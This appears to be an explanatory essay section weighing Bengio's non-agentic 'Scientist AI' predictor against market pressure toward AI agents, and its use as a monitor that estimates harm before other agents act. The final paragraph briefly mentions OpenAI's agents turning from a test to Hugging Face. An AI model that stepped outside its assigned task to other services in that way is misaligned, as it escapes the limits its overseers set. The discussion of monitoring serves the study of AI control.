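### Who would settle for a predictor?

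Even a safe oracle would do little good if everybody used agents instead, and Branwen's argument implies that they will. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, says that companies are trying to make their AIs act as agents because it makes business sense and their users want it. The pressure on organisations to delegate work to software also leads them to prefer software that can do the work. Mattsson and colleagues similarly expect market pressure to count against deliberately limited advice, because limiting advice makes the product less valuable to honest users.

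Bengio and colleagues argue that their predictor need not be less capable than a language model, because records of who said what contain all the information in the original text and a little more. In principle, the predictor could reproduce an ordinary model's predictions using the same kind of network, data and computing power, but nobody has yet tested whether current training methods can achieve this.

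They also say that ordinary software around a predictor could search databases, run experiments or call other programs, with the software's aims written out where people can inspect them. This answers much of Branwen's point about usefulness, but the combined system is an agent, and their safety argument doesn't cover agents built this way. A company that needs an agent to compete would need a further argument that the whole system is safe, which the paper leaves to future work.

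Using Scientist AI to check other systems depends less on winning customers away from agents, because a company could keep its agents and have the predictor estimate the harm from each action before they take it. A predictor that gave honest estimates might have stopped OpenAI's agents when they turned from the test to Hugging Face. But it would have to be fast enough to keep up with 1,200 agents and accurate about attacks nobody had seen before, and the company would have to accept the delays and refusals.
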